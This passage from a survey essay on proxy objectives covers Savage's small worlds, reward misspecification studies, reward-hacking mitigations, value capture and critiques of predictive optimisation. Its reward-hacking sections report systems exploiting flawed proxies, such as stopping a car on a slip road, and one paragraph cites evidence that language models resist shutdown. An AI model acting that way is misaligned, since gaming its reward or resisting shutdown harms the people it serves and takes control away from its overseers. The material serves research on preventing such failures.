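The case for separating facts from values starts after someone has decided what to predict. The admissions study predicted GPA, and using those predictions better cannot make up for what GPA leaves out. Changing a threshold changes who is admitted, but not the order of two applicants from the same group. If a promising researcher has a lower predicted GPA than a diligent applicant of the same race, the researcher will rank lower for every value of λ.

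A defender of the view can reply that developers should predict several outcomes and let the decision-maker weigh them. A police force might predict both how many arrests a recruit will make, *Y*₁, and how much the local community will trust them, *Y*₂. If *X* is the information in the application and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights that the police chief gives to the two outcomes, then

E[ *w*₁*Y*₁ + *w*₂*Y*₂ | *X* ] = *w*₁E[ *Y*₁ | *X* ] + *w*₂E[ *Y*₂ | *X* ].

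The left side is the recruit's expected value to the chief, and the right side needs only the two separate predictions. The chief can therefore choose the weights after the developers have finished, or change them every year, without anyone retraining the model. The reply is fully correct for values that add up in this way.

Some values cannot be calculated by scoring each outcome separately and adding the scores. Suppose the chief wants officers who are good at both parts of the job and has little use for anyone who is good at only one. Separate predictions might give a recruit a 0.5 probability of succeeding at each part, but the probability of succeeding at both could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The developers would have to predict success at both as well, so they need to know in advance that somebody cares about it.

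The more basic objection is that someone has to choose which outcomes to list. An outcome left off the list gets zero weight, whatever weight a decision-maker would have given it. Police forces already record arrests but would need a survey to measure trust, so a list compiled from existing records will probably include arrests and omit trust. Developers can add outcomes on request, but then the decision-maker's values guide the modelling from the start.

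A defender of this view can accept that values determine which outcomes are modelled, since the traditional account of science always allowed values to determine which questions are asked. Once the list of outcomes is fixed, a preference for arrests over trust need not affect the estimate of either. In practice, though, the person who sets the weights has often bought a finished system and cannot change the list.

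### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage met the same difficulty in the theory of rational choice, which tells people to choose the act with the highest expected value, given their probabilities and preferences. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) observed that in principle a person has just one decision to make, which is how to live, and would have to consider every possible state of the world to make it. He called the setting for that decision the grand world. Since nobody can reason on this scale, people isolate smaller decisions, whose settings he called small worlds.

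A small world groups many possible states together and treats some things as final outcomes even though their value is still uncertain. In one of Savage's examples, a man called Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. It seems natural to treat these as three sure rewards, even though the convertible is worth more if Jones can arrange a long holiday somewhere warm, and the cash is worth more if someone in his family falls ill.

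A description that is too coarse can lead to the wrong choice. In another of Savage's examples, a person going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance (an invented figure) that the picnic will be near water. A shopper who ignores the location may value each item by imagining its ideal use, a swim for the suit and a game for the racket.

| Purchase | Value near water (probability 0.3) | Value away from water (probability 0.7) | Expected value | Value when the shopper ignores location |
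|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing suit | 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 10 |
| Tennis racket | 2 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |

The suit scores higher under the coarse description, by 10 to 7, and the racket scores higher under the finer one, by 5.5 to 3.7, even though the shopper's tastes are the same in both cases. Savage explained this by arguing that the real consequences are things like playing a game, or sitting on a beach with a racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a racket.

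Coarseness does no harm if the shopper values the suit at 3.7 and the racket at 5.5, because these figures already average over the locations. But the shopper has to think about the locations to work out those figures. Similarly, an employer who treats a sale as a final outcome counts sales that lead to a loyal customer the same as sales that lead to a refund. This is safe only if the employer has checked that the difference would not change whom to hire.

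Savage also found a problem with the probabilities themselves. His theory works out people's probabilities from the bets they prefer, and the prizes in a small world may be worth more in some states than in others. Let *g* and *h* be two prizes, with *h* the better one, and let *P*(*B*) be the person's real probability for an event *B*. The probability that their bets imply is

*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × E[ *h* − *g* | *B* ] / E[ *h* − *g* ].

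The fraction compares how much the better prize adds when *B* happens with how much it adds on average. Suppose Jones thinks there is a 0.5 chance that he will get his holiday. Winning the convertible is worth 3 to him if he does and 1 if he doesn't, an average of 2, while winning nothing is worth 0. Then *Q*(*B*) = 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. With the car as the prize, he will bet as if the chance of the holiday were 0.75. Anyone who inferred his beliefs from these bets would overestimate how likely he thinks the holiday is, because the bets also reflect how much more he wants the car if he gets the holiday.

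Savage called a small world a "microcosm" if its probabilities match those of the grand world. A pseudo-microcosm satisfies all his rules of consistent choice but may still have the wrong probabilities, so checking a person's choices for consistency will not reveal the error. He thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he could not find a practical test and regarded that as a reason for caution. The problem matters more when analysts have to infer probabilities from people's choices than it does for a model like the hospital's, which estimates them from records of earlier patients' outcomes.

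Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, later looked for conditions under which a small world (a limited picture of the world) is adequate for a given decision, even though the decision-maker will become aware of more possibilities over time. *Making decisions in large worlds* takes up two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them. The paper concludes that rational choice in large worlds needs something beyond Savage's theory.

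Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct small worlds rather than simply finding them. On his account, an expected-value calculation is an argument by analogy, comparing a real decision to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The analogy is strongest for a lottery, where, as Savage noted, the number drawn ordinarily makes no difference to what a car is worth to the winner. It is fairly good for the hospital ward, where the staff have records of many earlier nights and broadly agree on what counts as becoming seriously ill. It is much weaker for an employer choosing someone who may stay for twenty years, because neither the employer nor the developers can list in advance everything about that person that will matter.

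## The view that a bad proxy is a specification error that can be corrected

Engineers can accept that nobody will ever list everything that matters and still treat each omission as a mistake to find and fix. On this view, the objective that designers write down approximates the one they intend. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this idea with a true reward function that scores every outcome according to the designer's preferences. That function is too complex to write out exactly, so the system optimises a proxy.

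The best evidence that an intended objective exists is that people can usually tell when a system has failed. If a program for speeding up traffic leaves a car stuck on a slip road, its designers will see at once that this isn't what they meant. They must be comparing the result with some standard that the written objective failed to capture. Researchers can also study the gap between the intended and written objectives in a simulator, where they define a true reward and a flawed proxy, train a system on the proxy alone, and measure what happens to the true reward.

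### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and too narrow a scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into three types.

A misweighted proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong weights, as in the employer's plain sum of sales and help to colleagues. A traffic reward might need to count both commuting time and acceleration, because hard acceleration raises carbon emissions. If the proxy gives acceleration too little weight, the system will allow too much of it.

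A designer makes an ontological error by using a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Suppose 19 cars are on a motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 slow to 50 km/h. If it stops on the slip road, the others continue at 60 km/h and the average is 19 × 60 / 20 = 57 km/h. Stopping the car gives a better score, even though its driver never arrives. In the simulator, small models learned to merge and larger ones learned to stop.

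A proxy has an error of scope when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. If a city monitors only its motorways because monitoring every road costs too much, its system may push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, the larger models earned less true reward than the smaller ones. This happened with one of the four misweighting errors, three of the four ontological errors and the one scope error. Nine cases are too few to rank the types of error by danger. Most of the proxies were clearly positively correlated with the true reward, so a designer who checked for a correlation would have found nothing wrong.

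In four of the five cases the true reward fell suddenly once the model reached a certain size. This makes it harder to correct errors as they appear, because tests on a smaller model would not have revealed the problem. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 88 per cent on the COVID-19 task but only 57 per cent on one of the traffic tasks, and every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

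### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a remedy that does not require designers to foresee every mistake. A robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and this evidence is reliable only for the settings the designer had in mind. The method has four steps:

1. The designer imagines a training environment and writes a reward that should produce good behaviour there.
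2. The robot works out how it would behave in that environment if it optimised the written reward.
3. It considers many candidates for the true reward, and raises the probability of those under which this behaviour would be good.
4. In a new environment, it chooses a plan that does as well as possible under the worst of the candidates that remain plausible.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w* · *φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*).

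Here *w* is a candidate set of true weights, *w̃* is the set the designer wrote, and *φ̃* measures how much of each feature, such as dirt or grass, the robot meets in the training environment when it follows *w̃*. The product *w* · *φ̃* is therefore the true value of that behaviour if *w* is correct. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards, and *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

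Suppose Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass, so she writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. On her training map, the robot can cross either six squares of dirt or three of grass. Under this reward, the dirt route scores −6 and the grass route scores −9, so the robot takes the dirt route.

Perhaps Alice doesn't really mind the grass, and the penalty should be only 1 per square. The grass route would then be worth −3, and she would have made a mistake by writing a reward that leads the robot over the dirt. For simplicity, suppose she had only two rewards to choose from, one leading to each route, and that β = 1. If the correct penalty is 3, the probability that she would write the reward she did is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹), or about 0.95. If it is 1, the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻³), or about 0.05. A robot that initially considered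 the two penalties equally likely should now be 95 per cent confident that Alice wants it to avoid grass.

The robot then encounters lava, which Alice forgot about and which her reward scores as 0. A short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses six squares of dirt. The written reward scores them −2 and −6, so a robot that took the reward literally would drive into the lava. Suppose the true value of a lava square could be −10, −1 or +10, and the robot initially treats these as equally likely. The training map had no lava, so Alice's reward would have worked equally well there whichever value was correct, and the robot has learned nothing about which one is.

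The short route is worth −12, −3 or +8, depending on the true value of lava, while the long one is worth −6 in every case. The short route averages about −2.3, so a robot that maximised the average would still cross the lava. It takes the long route only if it compares the worst cases, −12 and −6. To avoid the lava, the robot therefore has to be cautious as well as uncertain about the reward. The same caution would keep it away from a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the robot should ask the designer.

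They tested the method on small grid maps. In the hardest version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava more often than a robot that took the reward literally. The method did less well when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. In another test, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed during training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

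*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the idea for designers who write a separate reward for each training environment instead of a single reward that works in all of them. Both methods need a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only weighted sums of features, and they note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum would express what Alice wants. Someone still has to choose the features, so the method can correct a mistake only if the framing can already describe the right answer.

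### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues do without a list of candidate rewards and ask only that the proxy correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy π that someone has optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

*J*(π, *R*) < *J*(π_base, *R*).

The correlation requirement excludes proxies that nobody would choose, such as the exact opposite of the true reward, even though maximising that would do great harm. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold for failure. Mediocre results from optimising the proxy count as reward hacking only if the designer would have done better to keep the base policy.

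The definition also suggests a remedy. A system that stays near familiar behaviour, and so does not stop for good on a slip road, is more likely to remain where the correlation holds. To measure how far it has strayed, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure μ, which is the share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared divergence compares the occupancy of the two policies:

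χ² = E_π[ μ_π(*s*, *a*) / μ_base(*s*, *a*) − 1 ].

If some behaviour takes up half of the new policy's time but only a thousandth of the base policy's, the ratio is 500, and this behaviour alone adds about 250 to the average. They then prove that, for a proxy with correlation *r*,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × [ gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) χ²) ],

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of standard deviations under it. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 2. If χ² is 6.25, the true reward must have risen by at least (2 − 0.6 × 2.5) / 0.8, or about 0.6. If χ² is 100, the bound is (2 − 0.6 × 10) / 0.8 = −5, so the same rise in the proxy could hide a large loss. The theorem applies only if the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

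Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train systems to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A proxy with a stronger correlation needs a smaller penalty. Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions and grows more slowly as behaviour becomes unusual. Small differences in action can add up over many steps. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took almost the same actions as the base policy but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

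The table gives the median true reward from five training runs on each task. In the chatbot task, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one served as the proxy.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
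| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks, and in the traffic and insulin tasks it achieved most of what training on the true reward would have. In the pandemic task it barely improved on the base policy, although a far better policy existed. The results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose its strength, which a real designer could not do.

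### Training against many possible goals

A policy trained with this penalty still optimises one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the base policy. They call this set *C* and look for the policy that does best when an imaginary opponent picks the worst reward in it:

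max over π of [ min over *R* in *C* of *J*(π, *R*) ].

The set is infinite, but they found a formula for the opponent's best choice. If *P* is the gain in the proxy, in the same units as before, the guaranteed gain in the true reward is

*rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²).

With *r* = 0.8, *P* = 2 and χ² = 6.25, this is 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.7, slightly better than the 0.6 from the earlier bound. It is better because subtracting *P*² removes the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy already accounts for, and the opponent can exploit only what remains.

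Liu and colleagues compared their method with the penalty method on the same tasks, on a scale where the base policy scores 0.

| Task | True reward, penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
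| Chatbot | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training greatly reduced the possible loss in every task, but in the traffic and chatbot tasks it actually earned less reward than the penalty method. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how unusual a policy's behaviour is, and some of the difference in results arose because Liu and colleagues trained the one for worst-case training for longer. When they also trained the penalty method's network for longer, that method's true reward in the pandemic task rose from −1.04 to 1.18, almost level with worst-case training, but in traffic it fell from 16.91 to 10.26.

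Liu and colleagues also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out many bizarre rewards that the opponent could otherwise choose, and it shows which features a policy is most likely to exploit. In the pandemic task, the worst case was a gain of 0.65 when the opponent could use only the features in the proxy. The proxy left out political cost, and when the opponent could also use that feature, the worst case became a loss of 0.17. The guarantee covered only mistakes about the weights of features already listed.

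A designer also has to choose *r*, the proxy's correlation with a true reward that nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of *r* and kept the value that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This method avoids using the true reward but does not establish that the true reward lies in the chosen set. They warn that someone without medical knowledge could pick health measures for the diabetes task that have little to do with the patient's health. A policy trained on such a proxy would probably do badly even if the training were cautious.

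### Errors that do no harm

It is natural to assume that a proxy gets worse the more it differs from the true reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found exceptions when they analysed policy gradient, the usual method for training language models with rewards. In the simplest case they consider, training changes the model's tendency to give an answer *y* at the rate

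π(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *V*),

where π(*y*) is the current probability of the answer, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *V* is the average reward of the model's answers. An answer gains ground only if it is better than average, and it gains faster if the model already gives it often.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. The model gives the best answer with probability 0.001 and the mediocre one with probability 0.1, so the average reward *V* is about −0.82. The rate is 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the best answer and 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.16 for the mediocre one, which is almost 90 times as high. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time and then improves very slowly. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer is above average, and training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this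 error can save any amount of training time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

They sort reward errors by their effect on training. Underrating a mediocre answer can help if the model gives it more often than the best one. An error that leaves an answer's reward below the average is usually harmless, unless that answer is the best one. Overrating a bad answer is harmful, even if its reward stays below that of the best answer, because the model can get stuck on it for a while. If the bad answer gets the highest reward, the result can be reward hacking.

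Shang and colleagues prove that errors about answers the model almost never gives are also harmless over a fixed amount of training. The longer the training, the rarer those answers have to be, at an exponential rate. An error that does no harm in a short run may therefore cause reward hacking in a long one, so the proof is compatible with the finding that reward hacking tends to involve behaviour that used to be rare.

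Shang and colleagues also trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. They compared two rewards: half a point for each instruction followed, or one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. A designer therefore needs to know what the model can already do before deciding whether to give partial credit.

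Predicting which reward model will work best is harder. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and scored the results with a separate reward model. Reward models are usually evaluated by counting how often they score the better answer higher. Shang and colleagues' version of this measure ignores mistakes that are unlikely to do harm. It usually predicted the results of training better, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

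### Whether the intended objective comes first

All of this research assumes there is a true reward to approximate. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer knows it implicitly. But people often work out what they want while framing the problem, as Passi and Barocas's account of practitioners revising their targets suggests. An employer may start by wanting "good" staff and decide only after looking at the records how many lost sales a patient colleague is worth. Until then, the employer has no weighting of patience against sales for anyone to recover.

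In the diabetes simulator, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and the patient's health risk as the proxy, taking the point of view of a patient with little money. They assumed $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, and found that the larger model's safer treatment cost more overall. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator but treated health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Both teams reported reward hacking, and the simulator provided no basis for deciding which measure was the mistake.

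A defender can reply that correcting an error does not require a complete objective. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified if the resulting behaviour fails to meet the user's expectations. This can happen because users have false beliefs about the system or cannot work out what their reward will lead it to do. The paper's remedy includes asking users questions to find out what they originally intended. Alice had never thought about lava, but she already wanted her robot to survive, and a question about lava would have revealed this.

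This reply works well in Alice's case, because any sensible version of her goal rules out driving into lava. It works less well for the employer, who may form a preference only when asked, and a different question might have produced a different preference. It also doesn't help when people's settled goals conflict. The true reward in the COVID-19 simulator includes the political cost of restrictions, and an official who thinks health policy should ignore politics would say the proxy was right and the true reward was misspecified.

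## The view that some measures should not be maximised at all

Designers can correct a proxy only if they notice that it has gone wrong. The failure is easy to notice when a car is stuck on a slip road, but harder when the measure has changed what people count as success. Some critics therefore think that certain measures are useful to consult, but that no person or system should ever try to maximise them.

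### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clear and always in view, and they had no similar way to measure a good evening.

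He calls this value capture. It happens when people have values that are rich, subtle or still forming, their surroundings offer a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adjusted to their own circumstances. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that "the simplified version takes over". Merely using a measure does not count as capture. Someone might aim for a daily step count for a few months, check whether they feel healthier, and give it up if they don't. Capture can also leave stated values unchanged. An academic may sincerely claim to care about truth while judging every article by its citations.

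Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, American law schools had different missions, such as doing academic research or serving a local community, and applicants had to think about which kind of school they wanted. After the rankings began, a school that kept to an unusual mission usually fell in them and lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their missions. The schools may only have been responding to incentives, but Espeland and Sauder found that most applicants seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake.

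Employers also care about law school rankings, so it is hard to know how much the applicants' values had changed. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry describes a case with weaker incentives. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking simplified. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to improve their positions. No concrete reward depended on their rank, but they may have wanted the prestige.

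Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram to explain what people lose when their scores go up. Millgram argues that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their lives go. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as possible, and he came home happy. If he had let the scale determine what he valued, he might have kept climbing harder routes and dreading every trip. The scale would still have measured difficulty correctly, but his dread would not have affected his score.

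A better metric would not solve this problem, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter, in which people in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. It is more informative than an acre for sharing out land fairly, but only local people can judge how big one should be, so a distant government will prefer acres. Likewise, if all climbers could adjust the difficulty scale to suit themselves, nobody could use it to compare them. Choosing the metric freely doesn't help either, since someone who buys a step counter to overcome laziness still gets a goal designed for everyone.

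This argument depends on people being good at working out their own values. A person who would otherwise take no exercise may be better off with a crude target, and Nguyen accepts that the benefits of capture sometimes outweigh the harms. He does not measure how much worse off captured people are. But his argument exposes a weakness in the view that designers can correct bad proxies as they find them. After ten years of hiring and promoting by sales, a firm's managers may mean nothing more by "good" than high sales, and so would see nothing to correct in the model's results.

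### The case against predictive optimisation

Nguyen's argument concerns people who adopt a measure as their own goal, but many people are judged by a measure that somebody else chose. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about that person. One example is a system that admits college applicants by their predicted grades. Software that grades essays by imitating human graders falls outside this category because it doesn't predict the future, and a program that predicts which streets need more police falls outside it because it doesn't make decisions about individuals.

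Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws that they think such systems share.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions | A model correctly predicts that a student will drop out, but the student is moving to another city, so extra support will do little |
| The target differs from the construct | A child welfare tool predicts placement in foster care, because nobody can observe all maltreatment |
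| The training data differ from the people the system judges | In some places that use one US pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS had access to 137 features but did about as well as a simple formula with two |
| Some differences between groups have no technical fix | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated risk score cannot give both the same rate of false alarms |
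| People cannot properly contest decisions | An automated system in the Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their own |

Developers can reduce several of these flaws, but Wang and colleagues argue that doing so removes the appeal of these systems, which developers sell as accurate, fair and cheap. A lender would have to run experiments and wait years to see who repays before it could tell whether a loan decision helps or harms borrowers. It would also have to explain the model to people and pay staff to hear appeals so that they could contest decisions. These changes might improve the system, but it would no longer be quick or cheap.

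Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples by reviewing 387 news reports, academic papers, web pages and descriptions of modelling contests. They chose eight that were still in use, had enough documentation and were especially widespread or important in people's lives. These systems assess defendants, families reported to child welfare services, job applicants, students, borrowers, patients, people at risk of suicide and applicants for life insurance. The researchers reported concrete or partial evidence of each flaw in each system.

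This is good evidence that the flaws are common in high-stakes systems, but weaker evidence that they are unavoidable. The researchers chose the flaws and the cases at the same time, so the cases are not an independent test. "Partial" evidence can mean a study of a similar system or the researchers' own reasoning. For Velogica, the life insurance tool, all seven entries are partial. Wang and colleagues blame companies' secrecy for much of this, which is plausible, but secrecy is not evidence that a flaw is present.

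Wang and colleagues conclude that developers and the organisations that use these systems should have to justify them first. Until now, campaigners have had to demonstrate the harm done by one system after another. The researchers give two main reasons for the change. The flaws come from steps that every such system involves, so a new one will probably have them too. The systems also give some people power over others, which the public has accepted because of claims about accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the justification fails if those claims are false. The researchers list 27 questions that developers would have to answer satisfactorily before proceeding.

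The presumption allows exceptions. Wang and colleagues have little objection to a travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday and sends them advertisements. They ask for more justification when a decision has severe consequences, when it imposes a burden such as detention, and when people cannot go elsewhere. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) describes the limits of treating prediction as an isolated task and argues for designing systems around the interventions they lead to.

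Thomas and Uminsky's *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022) extends the criticism beyond predictions about individuals. Its cases include recommendation systems that promote radicalisation, an algorithm that led to the firing of well-loved teachers, and essay-grading software that rewards sophisticated nonsense. Video platforms, for example, may use watch time as a proxy for user satisfaction. Thomas and Uminsky still want organisations to use metrics. As in their earlier paper, *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), they recommend using several metrics at once, combining them with qualitative accounts and involving the people affected. Using several metrics makes it harder to exploit one at the expense of the others, but they can all omit the same thing.

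### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the difficulty affects anyone who tries to act by maximising a function. Decision theory advises people to maximise utility, a number that represents how good each outcome is. A broad utility function, which takes in everything that matters, could be right but is far too complicated for anyone to write down. People who want to apply decision theory are therefore left with a narrow function, such as profit, which is easy to write down but leaves things out. If the omitted features matter enough, maximising the narrow function will eventually make things worse than they were at the start, so people should not maximise it.

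Instead of writing a function to maximise, people could follow certain rules for their preferences. One such rule is that a person who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should prefer *a* to *c*. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey these rules acts as if they were maximising some utility function. Neth replies that the rules require only consistency. An employer who always prefers the applicant with higher predicted sales obeys them, and so could an AI system that kills everyone.

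Neth applies the dilemma to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Both rely on metrics he regards as proxies. But his conclusion applies only to the long run, and he allows that maximising a proxy can improve things for a while. He also suggests that proxies may be acceptable if people don't optimise them too hard. Penalising unusual behaviour, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, is one way to limit optimisation, so engineers can accept much of Neth's argument without giving up their work.

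### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's most practical suggestion is "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, start optimising it and watch whether things get better or worse overall. If things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling, not how large it is. The method does not guarantee an improvement, because things could get worse immediately, but it should prevent a long decline. Neth compares it to early stopping, a technique for limiting over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

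The method works badly when harm takes time to appear. In an invented example, each quarter in which a firm hires by predicted sales adds 2 to its true value immediately but subtracts 3 a year later, when disappointed customers leave. After four quarters the firm is 8 better off. In the fifth quarter it gains another 2 but the first loss arrives, so the total falls to 7 and the employer stops at this first sign of trouble. Four more losses of 3 follow, leaving the firm 5 worse off than when it started.

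The employer also needs to know why things are getting worse. In a recession, customers may leave regardless of how the employer hires, so it could abandon a model that was helping. In a boom, growth could hide the damage from a harmful model. Neth leaves this problem open. A large firm could keep its old hiring method in some branches and compare them with the rest, since a recession would affect both. Wang and colleagues want developers to provide this kind of causal evidence. But the comparison takes time and covers only the effects someone thinks to look for.

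Value capture makes the problem worse, because the people who are supposed to notice the decline may now judge success by the proxy. The method therefore needs someone who still judges the results by the original goal and has the authority to end the project. Neth points out that institutions may have legal or other reasons to continue even when a proxy is failing. With an AI system, people must also be able to switch it off. He cites some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

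### What refusing to optimise would cost

People use proxies when they cannot measure what they care about, and they would still use them if they refused to optimise. A manager interviewing applicants for a sales job may rely on how confident they seem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased, and that people can exercise it without stating their goals. Fixed rules are often crude and untested, and organised groups can lobby for rules that favour them. A model at least has a stated target that critics can challenge. Wang and colleagues also accept that formal systems can make discrimination easier to see, as an investigation of COMPAS showed.

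Using a proxy is different from maximising one. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts each applicant's risk of an accident. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and parents can't plan because they don't know when a child will qualify. A minimum age of 16 is also a proxy for safe driving, and a poor one, since some 15-year-olds would drive better than some adults. But families can't change when a child turns 16, and they know the date in advance.

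Another alternative is a partial lottery, which chooses at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Whether it selects better people than the model it replaces depends on how good that model was. Suppose that 100 applicants pass a basic test for ten jobs, and 30 of them would do well. A lottery will pick three of those 30 on average. If the model's top ten include five of them, the employer gets two fewer good employees by using the lottery. If the model predicts sales so narrowly that its top ten include only one, the employer gets two more. The employer can't tell which is the case without judging some staff by the fuller standard.

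The stakes are higher in medicine, where Wang and colleagues criticise a proposal by Kleinberg and others, separate from the college admissions study, to use predicted mortality to decide which older Americans receive hip and knee replacements. Giving lower-risk patients the operations planned for the riskiest 10 per cent would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die between one and twelve months later. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, or almost four for each futile operation avoided. Wang and colleagues doubt that patients would accept this, though they object less strongly to a model that reallocates surgery only from the riskiest 1 per cent. Their objection is serious, but refusing to use the model would leave the lower-risk patients waiting.

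Wang and colleagues prefer the way the United States distributed scarce COVID-19 vaccines, by broad categories such as age and occupation. Officials could give priority to health workers partly in recognition of the risks they had taken, and the public could understand and debate the order. Ranking people by their predicted risk of death might have saved more lives, if the predictions were accurate enough. Wang and colleagues do not estimate how many, so their example supports the benefits of categories better than it supports the claim that those benefits outweighed any additional deaths.

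Refusing shared targets can also make cooperation harder. Nguyen thinks clear common measures are worth having for carbon emissions and vaccination rates, because millions of people have to work towards the same thing. He would keep such measures out of areas like fitness and music, where people gain little by all pursuing the same goal. In an emergency, it may be right to push a measure for a few months even if maximising it for ever would do harm. How long that remains safe depends on what the measure leaves out and how much of that people can sacrifice to raise the score.

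## When does leaving something out make optimisation harmful?

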